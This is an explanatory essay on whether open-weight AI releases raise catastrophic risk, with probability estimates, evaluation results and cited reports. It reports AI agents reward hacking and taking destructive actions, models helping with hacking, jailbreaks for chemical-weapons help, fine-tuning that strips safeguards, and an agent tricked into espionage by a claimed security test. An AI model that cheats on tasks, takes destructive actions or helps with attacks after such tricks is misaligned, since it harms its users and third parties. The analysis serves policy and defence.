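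Cheating is also a small part of what goes wrong in ordinary use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 6 percent of them as reward hacking and 17 percent as destructive actions, and rated 3.4 percent of all incidents as severe. The reports are unverified user complaints, but they suggest that an agent that never cheats could still do a lot of damage.

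The ranking changes for other hazards. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 tries 2.3 percent of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 percent of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers, so it has an interest in good relations with the companies it ranks.

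The tracker's misuse figures are more relevant to catastrophe. Attempts to get forbidden help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4 percent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent with Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the at-least-one formula would give someone who tried 50 times a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once with Astra and a 95 percent chance with Neon. A company that runs its own model can close that person's account long before the fiftieth attempt, but the developer of an open-weight model can't cut off people who run the model themselves.

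### Why a release is permanent

The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, screen their requests and the model's answers, and fix the model later. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) explains that access rules and screening don't work for open-weight models, because people run them on their own machines. The only safeguards left are those the developer trained into the parameters, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

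Users can remove these safeguards by fine-tuning the model. Fewer than 100 examples can be enough, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Developers have also tried "unlearning", which is meant to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best versions withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data works better, because an attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge instead of restoring it.

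*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that people have published thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. It concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make this expensive. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose.

The developer of an open model can't recall the copies. It also can't see what people do with them, notice a pattern of abuse or trace an attack to the person responsible, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out. Attackers can also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

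For misuse, an open-weight release therefore means that n should count the people who can run the model and want to do harm with it, rather than the companies that build models. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe in a given year is 9.5 percent. If a closed developer's monitoring stopped 95 percent of the attempts that would have succeeded, the chance would be 0.5 percent.

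Fewer groups can run and fine-tune the largest models, which require expensive hardware and skilled staff. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore predicts that the risk will come mainly from well-resourced groups. These requirements rule out most lone attackers, but not governments or large criminal organisations.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The danger of a release should be measured by what it adds to the models people already have. In August 2025, OpenAI did this for its open-weight model, gpt-oss, by fine-tuning it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the fine-tuned model was still less capable on average than o3, a closed OpenAI model. It might have added some new biological capability, but not enough to advance the frontier significantly. OpenAI had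 reason to want a reassuring answer, though its researchers also warned that even small open models could become highly dangerous if progress continued at the same rate.

In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights came out. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the main results:

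| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws that let the model run any code it chose, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

A human expert would need about 20 hours for the full attack. The institutes had switched off the closed models' external safeguards to measure their maximum ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models. Kimi K3 helped with offensive work without objecting, despite its own safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

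The one complete attack was against an easy target. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the network was deliberately vulnerable and the evaluators had already given the model a way in. Even so, the result means anyone with enough hardware can now run a model that sometimes breaks through a poorly defended company network by itself.

The clearest known case of large-scale misuse involved a closed model. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it linked to the Chinese state had tricked Anthropic's coding agent into trying to spy on about 30 organisations by pretending that the work was a security test. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Keeping the model closed didn't prevent the attack, but it let Anthropic detect it. If the group had run an open-weight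 model on its own computers, only the victims would have had a chance to notice.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models and warns against treating this as evidence of safety. The lack of such misuse is some evidence about the older models, which people have had years to misuse, but much weaker evidence about Kimi K3 and its successors.

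### The case for giving defenders the same models

Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model's parameters directly, which closed developers rarely allow. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that closed developers often adopt safety techniques first developed on open models, and that the open community also learns from closed systems. Safety research on open models can lower q for every developer, including those that publish nothing. If it cut each developer's annual risk from 2 percent to 1 percent, five developers would have a combined risk of 4.9 percent a year, compared with 5.9 percent for three developers before the cut.

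Open models also help defenders who would otherwise need a company's permission. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners, and a hospital or a small country's power company is unlikely to be a priority for any developer. But most defenders may not need the best model. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, AI-run attacks have so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched software. They cite a British government estimate from March 2026 that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company costs about £65. A hospital could spend the same amount attacking a copy of its network to find out what needs fixing.

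The last argument is that no single owner can keep an open-weight model for private use. This is good protection against the exclusive access that could make a coup easier, but someone with an internal model much better than the best open one would still have an advantage.

Defenders have to be careful about which model they rely on, because an attacker who can take over a security agent by hiding instructions in an email has a way in. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, said that people who host an open-weight model themselves need to know that it behaves reasonably by default, because they don't have the safeguards a developer puts around the model. In his company's tests, the open models' default behavior was mostly worse than that of the leading closed ones, but they all cheated less than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

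### Using the lag to prepare

Open-weight models are usually a few months behind the best closed models, and perhaps six or seven months behind in cybersecurity. When a closed model first becomes able to find a certain kind of software flaw, its developer can give access to the people who maintain important software, so they can fix as many of these flaws as possible before an open model can find them too.

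How well this works depends on how fast they can make repairs. If defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every h months and the lag is L months, the share still open when the open model arrives is

2^(−L/h)

If the lag is six months and h is two months, 12.5 percent of the flaws remain. If the lag shrinks to three months, 35 percent remain. If the lag stays at six months but repairs take three times as long, half remain. Fixing flaws twice as fast helps as much as doubling the lag, without requiring anyone to hold back a model.

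AISI tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and concluded that defenders have a "short window to prepare", as quoted in Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The open models were further behind on long attacks against simulated networks than on narrow tests of particular skills. The long attacks measure whether a model can plan and carry out many steps by itself, so defenders may have a little more time than the narrow tests suggest.

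Closed developers can lengthen the window by giving defenders a model before selling it, as Anthropic did when it held Mythos back for several months. But this fails if defenders lack access during the window, as happened after the June order, or can't keep up with the work. Woodward and Rogoyski think AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

A lag of a few months would make little difference in biology. A software company can release a patch overnight, but developing a vaccine, testing it and vaccinating people takes much longer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* calls for broader investment in technology that would make society more resilient. That investment would have to begin well before a dangerous model exists. For biological risks, testing a model before its release therefore makes more sense than relying on the lag. *The 2026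 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends testing open-weight models after hostile fine-tuning, because an attacker would use them that way. Amodei argues that good rules could address these risks and still leave room for open-weight models.

### Many specialised models instead of one general model

Another proposal would broaden the field without requiring more companies to build frontier models. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argued for "expert orchestration", in which users could draw on thousands of specialised models instead of taking every question to the same general one. Independent "judges", themselves AI systems or models, would assess how accurate, lawful or unbiased each model's answers are. A "router" would then send each question to the most suitable model or split it among several. A legal question might go to a model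 trained on recent case law, and simple arithmetic to a small, cheap model.

Quirke and colleagues think this would be safer because a narrow model has fewer possible inputs to test and clearer right answers. Its developer could also fix a fault without harming its performance in unrelated fields. Small companies could contribute a good specialist model without paying to train a frontier model, which would reduce concentration. Most of the researchers work at Martian, which sells routing software, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

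Part of the case for having more developers rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority vote of independent judges is more reliable than one judge if each is right more often than not. If three independent judges are each right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time. Different companies' models tend to miss the same questions, so the true benefit probably lies between these two cases.

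The plan could also create a new bottleneck. If most people used the same router, its owner would decide which developers got any business, and a single fault could misdirect everyone's questions. Splitting up questions could also be dangerous, because each specialist might receive only a harmless-looking part of a harmful request. The router would then have to detect the harm, which makes it an important place for safeguards. The pool would still include general models for the hardest questions, so someone would have to keep building them.

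### Which kinds of widening add dangerous actors

Another closed frontier developer adds one more place where a catastrophe could start and one more set of model parameters that could be stolen. How much this raises the risk depends mostly on the new developer's safety practices. A sixth company with strong practices could add less risk than a carelessly developed model from one of the existing five.

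An open-weight release can greatly increase the number of dangerous actors, but only if it gives them an ability they didn't have before. A second model with the same ability adds little danger, because attackers already have the first. The danger therefore depends more on how capable the best open-weight model is than on how many companies publish one. A ban on older or weaker open models would barely reduce the risk of catastrophe, since people would keep their copies.

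Developers of specialised models add little risk of catastrophe as long as their models cover harmless subjects. A thousand models for contracts, crop diseases and tax returns are less worrying than one for designing viruses, so regulators would need to consider what a model can do as well as its size.

Nadella's version of a broader ecosystem, in which customers can switch models and keep what they have learned, doesn't by itself give anyone a dangerous new ability. It could even make AI safer, because customers could more easily drop a model that cheats. But they would need reliable public test results and would have to care about them. Many may prefer a cheaper model that cheats more often, especially if the cheating mostly harms other people.
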